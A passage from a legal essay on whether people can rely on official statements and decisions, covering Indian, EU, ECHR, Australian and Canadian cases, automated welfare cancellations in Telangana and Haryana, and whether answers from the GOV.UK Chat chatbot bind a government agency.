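The judges accepted the candidates' argument but did not give them jobs. More than six years had passed, and the judges thought it would harm the public to remove people who had been working as district judges since then.

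### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

Companies have the strongest claims when officials have confirmed a benefit to them individually. In *Edcons (MKS) Castings Pvt. Ltd. v. West Bengal State Electricity Board*, decided by the Supreme Court of India in August 2025, the board had inspected an iron foundry, approved a 25% discount for three years, signed an agreement and sent three bills at the lower rate. In November 2000 it announced that the foundry was not a "new industry" and did not qualify. The court held, without mentioning either doctrine, that the board could not justify changing its position after more than two years.

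Kundlas Loh Udyog, the company in the Himachal Pradesh case, had only the wording of a policy to rely on. The policy offered a 15% discount on electricity to "eligible" enterprises, which it defined to include existing factories that expanded. The company expanded its plant by almost 89% and obtained a certificate confirming the expansion. In 2022 the state replaced "eligible" with "new". The court accepted that the original word was a drafting error and that the state had always meant the discount for new factories. The company had already received a separate rebate for factories that expanded, and no official had approved the discount.

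This ruling weakens the position of anyone who relies on official text. The company had read a definition correctly, but the court preferred the state's account of what it had meant to write, which earlier electricity price orders supported. An ordinary reader would have little chance of spotting such a drafting error.

The court's judges have also disagreed somewhat about how much a state must prove. In January 2026 the court allowed an appeal by IFGL Refractories, a manufacturer, and repeated that any withdrawal of benefits must be proportionate to a public interest, according to LiveLaw's *State Must Abandon Colonial Mindset*. Two months later, different judges let Maharashtra withdraw an exemption from electricity duty that companies with their own power plants had received since 1994. The state wanted more revenue, and the judges said that courts do not examine in detail whether an economic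 policy is wise or sufficient, as Verdictum's *State Can Withdraw Tax Exemptions In Public Interest* reports. But they held that the companies should have had a year's notice to rearrange their finances.

Poor tenants in Delhi fared worse. In March 2020, during the COVID-19 lockdown, the chief minister said at a press conference that the government would pay the rent of people too poor to pay it. A judge ordered the government to decide how to carry out the promise. In 2026 two judges of the Delhi High Court overturned the order because the government had never put the promise into a notification, a circular or any other formal document. Verdictum's *Public Statements Made By Chief Minister Not Legally Enforceable Unless Formally Implemented* quotes them as saying that the statement was not enforceable even if citizens had believed it.

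The press conference addressed a whole city, so the ruling may not apply to an official who answers one person's question about her own case. But it favours claimants with paperwork, and a company applying for a tax break is much more likely to have it than a tenant.

### When the claimant has a ration card

Under the National Food Security Act 2013, households that a state government has identified as eligible are entitled to subsidised grain, which is currently free. The ration card records a household's status. If officials cancel the card of a household that still qualifies, they deny it grain that the law requires them to provide. The household does not have to show a promise or an expectation, and the state cannot defend the cancellation by saying that it has changed its policy in the public interest.

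The rule that a promise cannot override a statute therefore matters less to her than to a hotel owner, since the statute supports her claim. The rule would work against a family that was over the limit but had been told by an official that it could keep its card, because the family would be asking a court to enforce a representation the official had no power to make.

States have some freedom because they set the detailed criteria for choosing households. If a state lawfully tightens its criteria, a family that no longer meets them has at most an expectation. But most disputes over cancelled cards concern facts, such as whether a family owns a car. In those disputes, the family needs to know what the state believes about it and to have someone check whether that is correct.

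Under its rules, the central government expects states to make such a check. A minister told the Rajya Sabha (2022), the upper house of Parliament, that states may remove ineligible, duplicate or bogus cards "after proper verification as per their own norms". States had reported cancelling about 42.8 million cards between 2014 and 2021.

### How Samagra Vedika matched people to cars

In 2016, Telangana, a southern state of about 30 million people, stopped relying on field visits to check ration card holders and turned to a system called Samagra Vedika. The system builds a profile of each resident by combining government databases, such as those on vehicle ownership and property tax. According to The South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop illegal unified card plan*, groups that object to a new unified card in the state cite official correspondence showing that Samagra Vedika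 merged data from more than thirty departments into a "golden record" for each person.

Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) calls this technique *entity resolution*. Databases often have no shared identity number, so software compares names, addresses and other details to decide whether two records describe the same person. Because spellings vary, families move and many people share a name, strict matching misses some records that belong to the same person, and loose matching combines records of different people.

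Bismillah Bee's family lost its card because the system wrongly recorded the family as owning a car that belonged to a man with a similar name, according to *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*, a summary by the Reporters' Collective journalists who investigated the system. When people like her protested, officials tended to believe the software.

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in charge of the state's IT department, said in a 2019 speech that he could produce a person's "entire digital footprint" from a name with about 96% accuracy. HuffPost India (2020) obtained a video of the speech. He did not explain how this accuracy was measured, and even if the figure was right, it would not make the system safe for cancelling cards.

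Suppose 1,050 households hold ration cards, 50 of them are ineligible because they own a car, and the software is right about 96% of households in each group. It correctly flags 48 of the 50 car owners but also flags 40 of the 1,000 households without a car. If officials cancel every flagged card, 88 households lose their food, and 40 of them (45%) were entitled to it. An officer who visited the 88 homes could find most of those mistakes in a few days.

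The state wanted to replace visits because, Ranjan told Al Jazeera, the old system depended on officials' discretion, was open to misuse and led to corruption. Those are reasons to check officials' work against the data, but they don't explain why nobody checked whether the data matched a household's actual circumstances. Before cancelling any cards, Telangana could also have run the software on families its officers had recently visited and counted how often its results differed from the officers' findings.

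### What the Supreme Court ordered and what Telangana found

Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food security cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice, according to People's Democracy (2024), the newspaper of the Communist Party of India (Marxist). The Supreme Court of India's *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022) gives the number of cancelled cards as 1.9 million. Samagra Vedika was not responsible for all of these cancellations, since some came before the state adopted it. No public figure separates the earlier cancellations from the later ones.

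S. Q. Masood, an activist in Hyderabad, challenged the cancellations in the public interest. Telangana's High Court dismissed his case because the COVID-19 lockdown had ended. In April 2022 the Supreme Court directed the state to carry out field verification of every card it had cancelled under a 2016 central government directive, and to consider complaints from cardholders without undue delay. It also told the state's most senior civil servant to explain on oath what checks officials had made before cancelling the cards.

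The order is short and does not discuss algorithms, legitimate expectation or estoppel. The judges learned at the hearing that the state's computer system applied 17 criteria, according to Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards*. *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (Chowdhury, 2022) reports that they told the state's lawyer the case was "not a luxury litigation", because it concerned people who depend on rations. The judges did not restore any cards while the checks took place, so families who had wrongly lost their rations had to keep waiting for them.

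According to Al Jazeera's investigation, the state had processed 205,734 of 491,899 re-verification applications by July 2022. It found 15,471 of those applicants eligible, or about 7.5%. If the same share applied to all 1.9 million cards, officials would have wrongly cancelled about 143,000.

That estimate is unreliable because only about a quarter of the affected households had applied, and those who had died, moved away or given up could not be counted. Some families may have been eligible when they lost their cards and better off by 2022, while others may have become poor in the meantime. The estimate also depends on the judgement of the same state government that had cancelled the cards. Still, it shows that thousands of households had gone without food they were legally entitled to, some for years.

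Bee and at least four other women went to the Telangana High Court themselves. In November 2023 the court found two of them eligible, but they had to wait for the state to issue new cards. When Telangana invited applications for those cards in early 2024, it assessed the applications with Samagra Vedika, according to The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024).

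The state was free to withdraw the Maharashtra companies' tax exemption, but it should have given them a year to adjust. Telangana's cardholders had a stronger right and were given no notice. They lacked the means to enforce that right, because each family would have had to find out why its card had been cancelled and then find a lawyer. Masood's public interest case overcame this difficulty, but only after several years.

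### Haryana's living dead

In September 2022, 102-year-old Dhuli Chand put on wedding clothes and rode a chariot through the northern Indian city of Rohtak, with a band playing, to show officials that he was alive. His monthly old-age pension of 2,750 rupees (about $33) had stopped six months earlier because government records listed him as dead, according to the Pulitzer Center, which funded an investigation of the case.

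In June 2020, Haryana began using a new family database, the Parivar Pehchan Patra, to decide who qualified for benefits. It links several government databases to record each family's members and income. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) discusses it alongside Samagra Vedika and failures in payments based on Aadhaar, the national identity system.

The chief minister told the Haryana Assembly (2023) that the state had stopped 104,655 pensions between the start of 2022 and 18 February 2023 because of the database. After re-verification, it restored 67,614 of them, or 65%. The stopped pensions included those for widows and disabled people as well as the elderly, and the state stopped them for various reasons, so most of the recipients had probably not been recorded as dead.

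The chief minister answered by blaming the claimants, saying their pensions had been stopped on the basis of information they had provided themselves. That may explain some errors in reported income, but it is unlikely to explain why Chand was recorded as dead. The state gave a similar explanation for withdrawing ration cards from 960,235 families in December 2022 (Haryana Assembly, *Survey of Eligible Families*, 2023).

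Haryana's 65% and Telangana's 7.5% cannot be compared directly, because the first is a share of all the pensions Haryana stopped and the second is a share of the applications Telangana had processed. But Haryana reversed almost two-thirds of its decisions to stop pensions after looking again, so it clearly should have checked those cases before it stopped paying.

Chand's pension came from a state scheme, not from the food security legislation. He could still argue that he met the scheme's conditions, because he was alive, over 60 and had a low income. *Punjab Communications* would also support him, because he was already receiving the benefit and could expect it to continue. If Haryana had abolished the scheme, he would have had only that expectation to rely on, and the state could have defeated it by proving a sufficient public interest.

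Between July 2022 and mid-March 2023, Haryana also used the same database to find 39,175 people who qualified for an old-age pension and award them one without waiting for them to apply, according to another answer to the Haryana Assembly (2023). Officials asked each of them for consent first. They could have contacted Chand in the same way before they stopped his pension.

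## What do EU law and the European Convention on Human Rights protect?

EU law and the European Convention on Human Rights can help people who relied on an official decision or statement, in addition to the law of their own country. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets EU law. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the Convention, a separate treaty among 46 states. The UK has left the EU, but the Convention still binds it.

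The Court of Justice of the European Union and the European Court of Human Rights use the term "legitimate expectation" differently. In EU law, a legitimate expectation limits what authorities may do after they have raised it. The Convention protects an expectation only if it amounts to a kind of property.

### Official information under EU law

In EU law, an authority creates a legitimate expectation by giving someone "precise assurances". Nordic Procurement Enforcement's *Legitimate expectations* quotes the courts' definition of these as "precise, unconditional and consistent information from authorised and reliable sources". The information can come "in whatever form", according to the judgment quoted in Lexxion's *Legitimate Expectations and the “Right” to State Aid*, so an email may count as much as a formal letter.

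A claim can fail on any part of the definition. In the dispute Lexxion describes, the applicants complained that the European Commission had given them inconsistent information about state aid. The General Court, the first court to hear many cases against EU institutions, dismissed the claim.

The claimant must also have been as careful as a prudent person in the same position. In *Van den Bergh en Jurgens* (1987), margarine makers objected when the Commission subsidised cheap butter for Christmas. The Court of Justice held that traders cannot rely on the principle if a prudent trader could have foreseen the measure.

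*Mulder* (1988) is the best-known successful claim. A Dutch dairy farmer accepted a European Community premium in return for selling no milk for five years. When he wanted to resume in 1984, the Community had introduced milk quotas based on each farm's recent production, and he got no quota because he had produced nothing.

The Court of Justice held that the farmer could not expect the market rules to stay the same, but could expect not to suffer specifically because he had accepted the Community's offer. The court declared the quota rules invalid insofar as they left out farmers like him, and in 1992 it held the Community liable for the losses this had caused.

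EU institutions can also be held to a formal decision they made by mistake. In *De Compte* (1997), the European Parliament recognised an official's illness as work-related, then withdrew the decision about three months later because it was unlawful. The Court of Justice set aside the withdrawal because the official had been entitled to trust the original decision.

### When national agencies must follow the EU principle

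National agencies must respect the principle of legitimate expectations when they use powers that come from EU law, as VATupdate's *Good things to remember about the EU principles* (2020) explains. It cites *Elmeka*, in which a Greek shipping company had relied on a tax office's view that its services were exempt from VAT. The Court of Justice left the Greek court to decide whether a reasonably prudent business would have trusted that view and believed that the office had the power to give it.

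The principle therefore covers matters such as VAT, customs and farm subsidies. National law governs most welfare benefits, so the EU principle would probably not have helped the parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

EU law does not protect reliance on an answer that contradicts clear EU legislation, even if the answer is precise and comes from the responsible agency. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 14 July 2022* (2022) concerned Sense, a Dutch pig farm that wanted subsidy entitlements reserved for young farmers. The EU regulation required the farmer to be no more than 40 in the year of the application. One of the farm's two partners had turned 41 on 21 January 2018.

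Staff at the Dutch agency responsible for these subsidies told the farm by phone in March and April 2018 that it qualified, because she had been under 41 for part of the year. The minister rejected the application in early January 2019. Days later, staff repeated the wrong advice by phone and confirmed it by email.

The Court of Justice held that Sense could not use either the EU principle or its Dutch equivalent to obtain a subsidy that the regulation clearly ruled out. Otherwise EU rules would vary from country to country according to officials' mistakes, which could distort competition between farmers and cost the EU money.

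But Sense could still ask the Dutch courts for damages under the Dutch principle of protected trust. Because of the wrong advice, the farm had not bought entitlements that would have brought in subsidies. If the entitlements would have cost €4,000 and brought in €10,000, for example, its loss would be €6,000. The compensation must come from the national budget, must not amount to the forbidden subsidy, and must not distort competition.

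Customs law has a written rule on official errors. Under Article 119 of the Union Customs Code, a trader whom customs officials undercharged by mistake does not have to pay the difference if it acted in good faith and could not reasonably have detected the error. Courts consider how complex the rules were, how experienced the trader was and how much care it took. Under the code, traders can also ask in advance for a binding decision on how customs will classify their goods, which is normally valid for three years.

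### Careful examination and good administration

EU law also regulates how authorities reach decisions, even when nobody has relied on a statement. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a German university imported a Japanese electron microscope and applied for an exemption from customs duty, which was available only if no manufacturer in the Community made an equivalent instrument. The Commission refused, relying on a group of experts.

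The Court of Justice found that the experts lacked the scientific knowledge they needed and that the university had no chance to explain its case to them. It held that an institution with discretion must examine "carefully and impartially all the relevant aspects of the individual case", hear the person concerned and give adequate reasons.

The Commission had made the same kind of mistake as an official who acts on a risk score without knowing whether the tool can assess the case. But the judgment concerned one decision about one microscope, and it did not expressly require authorities to test a method before using it on thousands of people. The EU regulates the testing of AI systems mainly through the AI Act.

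Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights turns these requirements into a right to good administration. People are entitled to have their affairs handled impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time. They are also entitled to be heard before an adverse decision, to see their file, to be given reasons and to be compensated for damage the EU causes.

Article 41 binds only the EU's own institutions, bodies, offices and agencies, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *YS* (2014), so it does not bind a national benefits office. However, in *H.N.*, an Irish asylum case from the same year, the court held that the article reflects a general principle, which national authorities must follow when they apply EU law. A customs officer in Rotterdam must therefore handle a case with care, even though Article 41 does not apply to her.

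### Čakarević v Croatia

Ilinka Čakarević, an unskilled worker from Rijeka in Croatia, lost her job in December 1995 when her employer became insolvent. She had depression and could not work. The European Court of Human Rights describes what followed in *Case of Čakarević v. Croatia* (2018).

In Croatia, women who had worked for 25 years could receive unemployment benefit until they found another job. Čakarević was two months short, so she received a time-limited benefit. In June 1997 she sent in a medical certificate, and the employment bureau extended her payments "until further notice", at about €59 a month.

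The law limited extensions for illness to twelve months, but the decision did not mention this. The bureau also added two years to her employment record because it had been paying her pension contributions, so she could have thought she had passed the 25-year threshold. In 1999 the bureau issued her a benefit card.

In March 2001 the bureau noticed its mistake and cancelled her entitlement from June 1998. It then told her to repay about €2,600 and sued when she did not. A court in Rijeka rejected the claim in 2006 because she had not concealed anything or misled the bureau. A higher court reversed that decision in 2009 and ordered her to repay everything with interest.

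The bureau offered to let her pay in sixty monthly instalments of about €43 before interest, but she had no income. It then tried to take the money from her bank account. She had no active account, so it asked a court to let it seize her belongings.

#### Why her expectation was a possession

Čakarević relied on Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 to the Convention, which protects the "peaceful enjoyment" of possessions. Croatia argued that the money had always belonged to the state and that she should have known about the twelve-month limit because the law was clear and public.

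The judges gave "possessions" a wider meaning than Croatian law did. They held that people should normally be able to rely on a final official decision in their favour, even if it was mistaken, provided neither they nor anyone acting for them contributed to the mistake. An authority may cancel such a decision for the future, but it usually needs weighty reasons to cancel it retroactively.

Čakarević had done nothing to cause the error and had accepted the payments in good faith. The decision had not told her about the time limit, and the bureau had kept paying her for almost three years after it expired. Because she needed the money to live on, the judges also considered what she could reasonably have believed when she received and spent it. A later ruling that she had never been entitled to the money did not change what she could reasonably have believed at the time.

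The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 1 of Protocol No. 1* (2025), prepared by the court's staff, explains that an expectation is protected only if it is more than a hope and rests on a legal provision or a legal act. Favourable statements by politicians are not enough. The tenants in Delhi who believed the chief minister's promise to pay their rent would probably have failed this test too.

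#### Why recovery was disproportionate

States may interfere with possessions if they act lawfully, pursue a legitimate aim and strike a fair balance between the public interest and the individual's. The judges accepted that recovering money paid by mistake is a legitimate aim. They doubted whether the Croatian courts had applied the right law, but decided the case on whether the interference struck a fair balance.

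In Čakarević v. Croatia, the European Court of Human Rights held that the state should not, in principle, correct its own mistakes at the expense of the person affected, especially when no other private interest is at stake. Croatia had demanded that Čakarević repay the full amount plus interest, so the state bore none of the cost of its error. The payments had been small, and she had spent them on basic living costs. The Croatian courts had not considered her health or poverty, and repaying the money even in sixty instalments would have threatened her ability to support herself.

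The court found a violation and awarded her €2,600 in damages, roughly the sum the bureau had originally demanded. By then, she had been disputing the debt for 17 years.

Sense received official advice in three phone calls and by email, but could not get the subsidy. Čakarević had not asked anyone whether her payments were correct, and she won even though the legislation was clear. Part of the reason for the different outcomes is that Sense wanted a payment it had never received, while Čakarević wanted to keep money she had already spent. K's case in England also depended on that difference.

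### Stopping a benefit and reclaiming it

The state can also harm people by stopping a benefit it granted by mistake, even if it lets them keep what they have received. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Moskal v. Poland* (2009) concerned Maria Moskal, who had worked for 31 years and had a son with asthma. In August 2001 the Polish social security board granted her an early-retirement pension for parents of seriously ill children. She had to stop working to receive it, so she resigned two days later.

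Ten months after the first decision, the board reviewed the medical file and decided that her son had not been ill enough. It almost immediately stopped her pension, which was her only income. She had sent in a genuine certificate from a specialist and could not have known that the board would later disagree with it.

The judges accepted that authorities must generally be able to correct their mistakes, even careless ones, because otherwise some people would keep benefits that the state had refused to others in the same position. But they found that Moskal had borne an excessive burden. She had given up her job and was unlikely to find another easily. Poland took three years to grant her a different benefit, which was worth about half as much and came without interest on most of the arrears.

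The court was divided. Bratza, Hirvelä and Bianku (2009), in *Case of Moskal v. Poland, Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion*, said the case was of considerable importance because many similar claims against Poland were pending. In *Čakarević*, the court distinguished Moskal's loss of future payments from a demand to return past ones, and found the general rule that authorities may correct their mistakes less relevant to the latter.

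### How later judgments apply and limit the rule

*Romeva v. North Macedonia* (2019), a European Court of Human Rights case, concerned an error in an agency's own records. Olgica Romeva applied for a pension in 2000, giving only basic details such as her address and identification number. The pension fund calculated from its records that she had worked for more than 35 years and granted the pension the next day.

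An audit in 2007 found that her employment booklet was missing from the fund's records. The fund decided that she had not worked from 1963 to 1967, cancelled the pension and sued her for seven years of payments, a total of 645,138 denars, or about a hundred times her first monthly payment. North Macedonia accused her of knowingly hiding the gap, but the judges found no evidence of bad faith. Employers had supplied the data, and the fund had been responsible for checking it.

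The court found a violation and, according to its guide, asked the government not to enforce the remaining debt. People whose benefits depend on linked databases are often in Romeva's position, because they neither enter the data nor see it before the agency decides.

*Casarin v Italy* (2021) set out conditions for protecting people who receive money by mistake. Amelia Casarin had moved from the education ministry to Italy's social security institute, which paid her a salary supplement for years and then reclaimed €13,288.39. ECHRCaseLaw's *The decision to reimburse the applicant for compensation as a civil servant* summarises the conditions, which include these:

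- The recipient asked for the payment in good faith, or the authority paid it on its own initiative.
- A public body made the payment after a formal procedure that people could presume to be correct.
- The payment had an apparent basis in law, regulations or a contract.
- It did not result from a simple calculation error that the recipient could have detected, if necessary with an expert's help.
- It continued long enough to seem permanent, and the authority had not reserved the right to reclaim it.

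Casarin met the conditions and won. A claimant who receives €5,000 instead of €500 one month because of a benefits software error would probably not meet them, because the mistake is obvious and the payment is a one-off. A claimant who receives slightly too much every month because the software applies the wrong rule has a much better case. The Dutch childcare advances would probably fail the last condition because they were provisional.

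Italian courts then asked their Constitutional Court to rule that public bodies could not reclaim wages or unemployment benefits that people had received in good faith and reasonably trusted. The Court refused in *Judgment No 8 Year 2023* (2023). It read the Strasbourg cases as prohibiting only disproportionate recovery. Public bodies must take account of the person's circumstances, and may have to accept repayment in instalments or only part of the money.

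That reading does not bind other countries, and it leaves open how much hardship a claimant must show. The option to pay in instalments did not make the demand fair for Čakarević, though it may be fair for someone with a steady salary. Italian legislation goes further for some overpaid pensions and social security benefits and bars recovery unless the recipient knew about the mistake.

### Protection for someone who never asked

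A UK claimant can use these judgments in a claim about a benefit debt, because the Human Rights Act 1998 requires UK courts to take Strasbourg decisions into account. Williams's *Overpayments* (June 2023), a second article for welfare advisers, compares *Čakarević* with K's case. The High Court relied on K's repeated checks with DWP, whereas Čakarević had made none but had received a formal decision that did not mention the rule she failed to meet.

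Claimants who rely on the Convention still have to go to the High Court. The Upper Tribunal held in IL's case that universal credit overpayments remain legally recoverable despite *Čakarević*, but said the judgment could be relevant when someone challenges DWP's refusal to waive a debt.

That argument might have helped IL, because DWP kept paying him after he declared his pension. A judge would need to know what DWP had told him about the rules when it made the award, how he had spent the money and how badly repayment would affect him.

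Under the Convention, the award alone can be enough to protect a claimant, even without repeated answers like K's, if the claimant gave the agency the facts it needed, had no reason to suspect a mistake and would bear an excessive burden if they had to repay.

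## Does a chatbot's answer or an automated letter bind the agency?

DWP staff had told K she was entitled to the money, and Čakarević had a formal decision from her employment bureau. But when software generates the message, an agency can argue that none of its officials said or decided anything. The Australian tax office won a case on that argument in 2018.

### A letter its sender had not read

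Joe Pintarich filed four years of Australian tax returns late. By November 2014 he owed A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). His accountant asked the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) to cancel all the interest, which it had the power to do.

Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, discussed it with Pintarich by phone. Pintarich remembered him saying that if he paid by February 2015 it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for this in writing to show his bank. In his note of the call, Celantano instead wrote that Pintarich had to pay the tax while the ATO considered the interest.

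The following Monday, Celantano typed some details into a template and the system sent a letter. In it, the ATO agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this "payout figure" as including estimated interest. Celantano had not read the letter. According to Accountants Daily, the ATO later explained that the system did not let him view or change it before it went out. Pintarich's bank relied on the letter when it lent him the money, and he paid the full sum on the due date.

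The ATO then told him it was still considering the interest. In May 2015 it refused to cancel most of it and asked for A$344,604.90. It later admitted it had sent the letter in error, and in 2016 it agreed to cancel part of the interest. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the ATO had already cancelled the interest in December 2014 and could not decide the question again.

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed with Pintarich that the letter, read naturally, meant A$839,115.43 would settle the whole debt. But they dismissed his appeal because, in their view, a decision to cancel interest requires an officer to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. Celantano had decided only to give Pintarich time to pay. He had reached no conclusion on the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he could not cancel more than A$75,000. The judges accepted that the result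 might seem unfair, but they expected such mistakes to be rare.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the law had to recognise that technology "has altered how decisions are in fact made". He would have asked whether the officer was following the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would see the letter as a decision. Celantano had the authority to cancel the interest and had deliberately generated the letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. He also noted that the bank might not have lent the money without the letter.

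The court did not decide whether Pintarich's reliance protected him. At the hearing, the judges asked whether he wanted to argue contract or estoppel, but all three refused to let him add those arguments because the ATO might have brought different evidence if he had raised them at trial. The case is therefore a precedent on what counts as a decision, and someone in his position could still argue estoppel at trial.

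The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, so single judges of the Federal Court must still follow the ruling. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, called the refusal a missed opportunity. She doubted that such errors would be rare, citing a list of 29 legislative provisions that let computers make decisions for 11 federal agencies. Where such a provision applies, the agency cannot easily disown the computer's output, but Pintarich had no such provision to rely on.

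Woellner (2020), in *It is a bad look*, accepts that the ATO may have been technically right, but thinks it was harsh to insist on the interest when its own error had caused the problem. The ATO defended the mental-process requirement in its formal response to the case. Sladen Legal, a law firm, calls the ATO's views "troubling" in *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*. The ATO did remove the unclear wording from the template.

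This reasoning should be less of an obstacle in England. K's claim depended on what DWP had told her, and English judges ask how the recipient would reasonably have understood a statement, regardless of what the official intended. Pintarich's letter was addressed to him, named a sum and invited him to pay it, so it would be a good basis for a legitimate expectation.

### What a chatbot user would have to overcome

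A chatbot's answer is much less like K's conversations than Pintarich's letter is.

#### Whether the chatbot speaks for the agency

GDS, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, manages GOV.UK Chat "on behalf of the Crown", while DWP runs universal credit. A claimant who wants DWP to honour the chatbot's answer must therefore explain why one department's software should bind another. She could argue that the government presents GOV.UK as a single official source and encouraged people to use the chatbot instead of calling a helpline. DWP could reply that none of its staff gave or checked the answer, and that Parliament left the decision on recovering overpaid benefit to DWP's minister.

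An agency would struggle to argue that nobody is responsible for what its chatbot tells people. Air Canada tried this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt flew at full price, and the airline then refused a refund because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

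Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

#### Whether the answer is specific enough

DWP staff told K that her own award was correct. GOV.UK Chat cannot give that kind of assurance because, according to the Government Digital Service's October 2025 privacy notice, it has no access to the universal credit service or to the details people give when they use other government services. It can describe a rule, but English courts give people less protection when they rely on general guidance than when they rely on an assurance about their own case.

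A chatbot can apply the rule to the facts in the question. If a parent writes that her son is 17 and has just started an apprenticeship, and the chatbot answers "Yes, you will still get the extra amount", that answer falls somewhere between a web page and a personal letter.

Blank and Osofsky (2023), in *Automated Agencies*, propose a different dividing line for the United States. They studied automated guidance across the federal government and interviewed the officials who run it. Some tools, such as the immigration service's virtual assistant, Emma, give everyone the same answer to a question. Others, such as the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, ask a series of questions and tailor the answer to the replies.

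Blank and Osofsky would let people hold an agency to general answers that don't conflict with the law, but not to tailored answers, because these are only as good as the information the user enters. For example, a taxpayer could ask about equipment, ignore the condition that it must be for a business, and get a favourable answer. English courts are more willing to protect a person who received an individual answer, but only if she disclosed everything relevant. GOV.UK Chat's replies vary with what the user types, so they are closer to the tailored answers that Blank and Osofsky would not make binding.

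#### Whether a warning defeats the claim

People must accept the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025) terms before using the chatbot. These terms state, "You are responsible for checking the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat's answers." The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app* terms also apply and include the statement "We do not publish advice on the GOV.UK app". *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) describes the tool as experimental and has a section headed "Double-check your answers".

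These warnings are the government's best defence. An expectation can arise only from a statement with no relevant qualification, and a reader who has accepted the terms knows that any answer might be wrong.

A claimant can reply that the same warning accompanies every answer, so it gives her no reason to doubt any particular one, and that the government promised "clear, reliable answers" when it launched the tool. She can also argue that she did the checking GDS asked for if she read the pages linked from the answer and still could not tell whether an apprenticeship counted.

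*Moffatt* offers some support. The chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. However, Air Canada never produced the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so the tribunal did not have to weigh a disclaimer like GOV.UK Chat's. English courts have also been stricter with readers of official guidance. In *Gaines-Cooper* the taxpayers lost partly because the court thought they should have checked the law themselves.

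How people understand such warnings also matters, since judges ask what a reasonable reader would have thought. In *Disclaimers*, Cauble surveyed 2,404 people about US tax guidance. The Interactive Tax Assistant's disclaimer cites a section of the tax code without explaining it. In two scenarios where the tool misled a taxpayer, 36% and 49% of respondents thought the taxpayer would not face penalties. One respondent asked what the point was if "they're not responsible for the advice they provide."

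GOV.UK Chat's warning is much plainer. The Government Digital Service (2024) wanted users to see and understand it, and new users see it before they ask anything. A warning designed this way makes it harder for a claimant to argue that she did not know the answer might be wrong.

#### Whether the user disclosed the facts

A claimant must have disclosed all the relevant facts, but GOV.UK Chat's users agree not to enter personal data. A filter removes common kinds of it, and the system aims to withhold any answer that contains it. A parent can still mention her son's apprenticeship without naming him, but she may not know that she needs to, whereas a DWP official might have asked what kind of course he was taking. The tax advisers Ross Martin warn that leaving key information out of a question can produce an answer that does not fit the person's circumstances.

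A parent who mentions the apprenticeship only to GOV.UK Chat has not reported a change of circumstances to DWP, so DWP could say that she caused the overpayment herself. K avoided this problem because the officials who answered her worked for the department that needed the information.

#### How to prove what the chatbot said

Moffatt kept a screenshot, and the tribunal quoted the chatbot's words from it. LITRG and Ross Martin both recommend that users of GOV.UK Chat take screenshots. Asking the same question again later is a poor substitute, because a language model may answer differently and the guidance may have changed.

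Under the October 2025 privacy notice, GDS keeps conversations on its servers for 12 months and then deletes them. Users can ask for a copy of their personal data, but they can no longer see chats they have cleared to start a new topic. K learned of her overpayment after 18 months. If she had used the chatbot and not taken screenshots, her earliest conversations could have been deleted before she knew she needed them.

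The American agencies that Blank and Osofsky studied kept no public archive of past answers. Some officials thought people did not rely on the tools, and all of them agreed that people could not legally do so. Blank and Osofsky recommend a public archive of changes, a date on every answer and a written record that users can download. An archive would suit tools with scripted answers, but GOV.UK Chat writes a new reply each time, so a downloadable record would be more useful to its users.

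#### When the answer misstates the law

One official told Blank and Osofsky that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", because lawyers and other staff had approved every answer in advance. Nobody approves GOV.UK Chat's replies before users see them, so its developers cannot make the same claim.

If a reply is wrong about the law, the agency usually cannot fix the error by honouring the reply. In Blank and Osofsky's example, the Interactive Tax Assistant leads a graduate to believe that the cost of a business degree is tax deductible. The graduate takes the course but cannot claim the deduction, because tax law forbids it. *Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025) uses this example to illustrate how little legal relief misled users have. At most, the graduate might escape a penalty by showing reasonable cause and good faith. Blank and Osofsky want agencies to accept reasonable reliance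 on either type of tool as a defence to penalties.

A UK benefit claimant can fare better than the graduate, as K did, because DWP may choose not to recover an overpayment.

Someone who cannot hold an agency to an answer might claim compensation instead. Moffatt won C$650.88, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the reduced fares, for *negligent misrepresentation*. This claim requires a careless and misleading statement from someone who owed a duty of care, and a loss caused by reasonable reliance on that statement.

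The tribunal found a duty of care because Air Canada was selling a service to a customer. A parent using a free government chatbot is not a customer in that sense, and the GOV.UK app's terms exclude liability for negligence and for lost benefits as far as the law allows. Wong, writing in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, considers it an open question whether any chatbot provider owes this duty in England. He thinks courts should look at what the provider said the chatbot could do. He also argues that a general disclaimer should not remove the duty entirely, just as it would not for a person paid to give detailed legal or medical advice.

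### K's case with a chatbot in place of the officials

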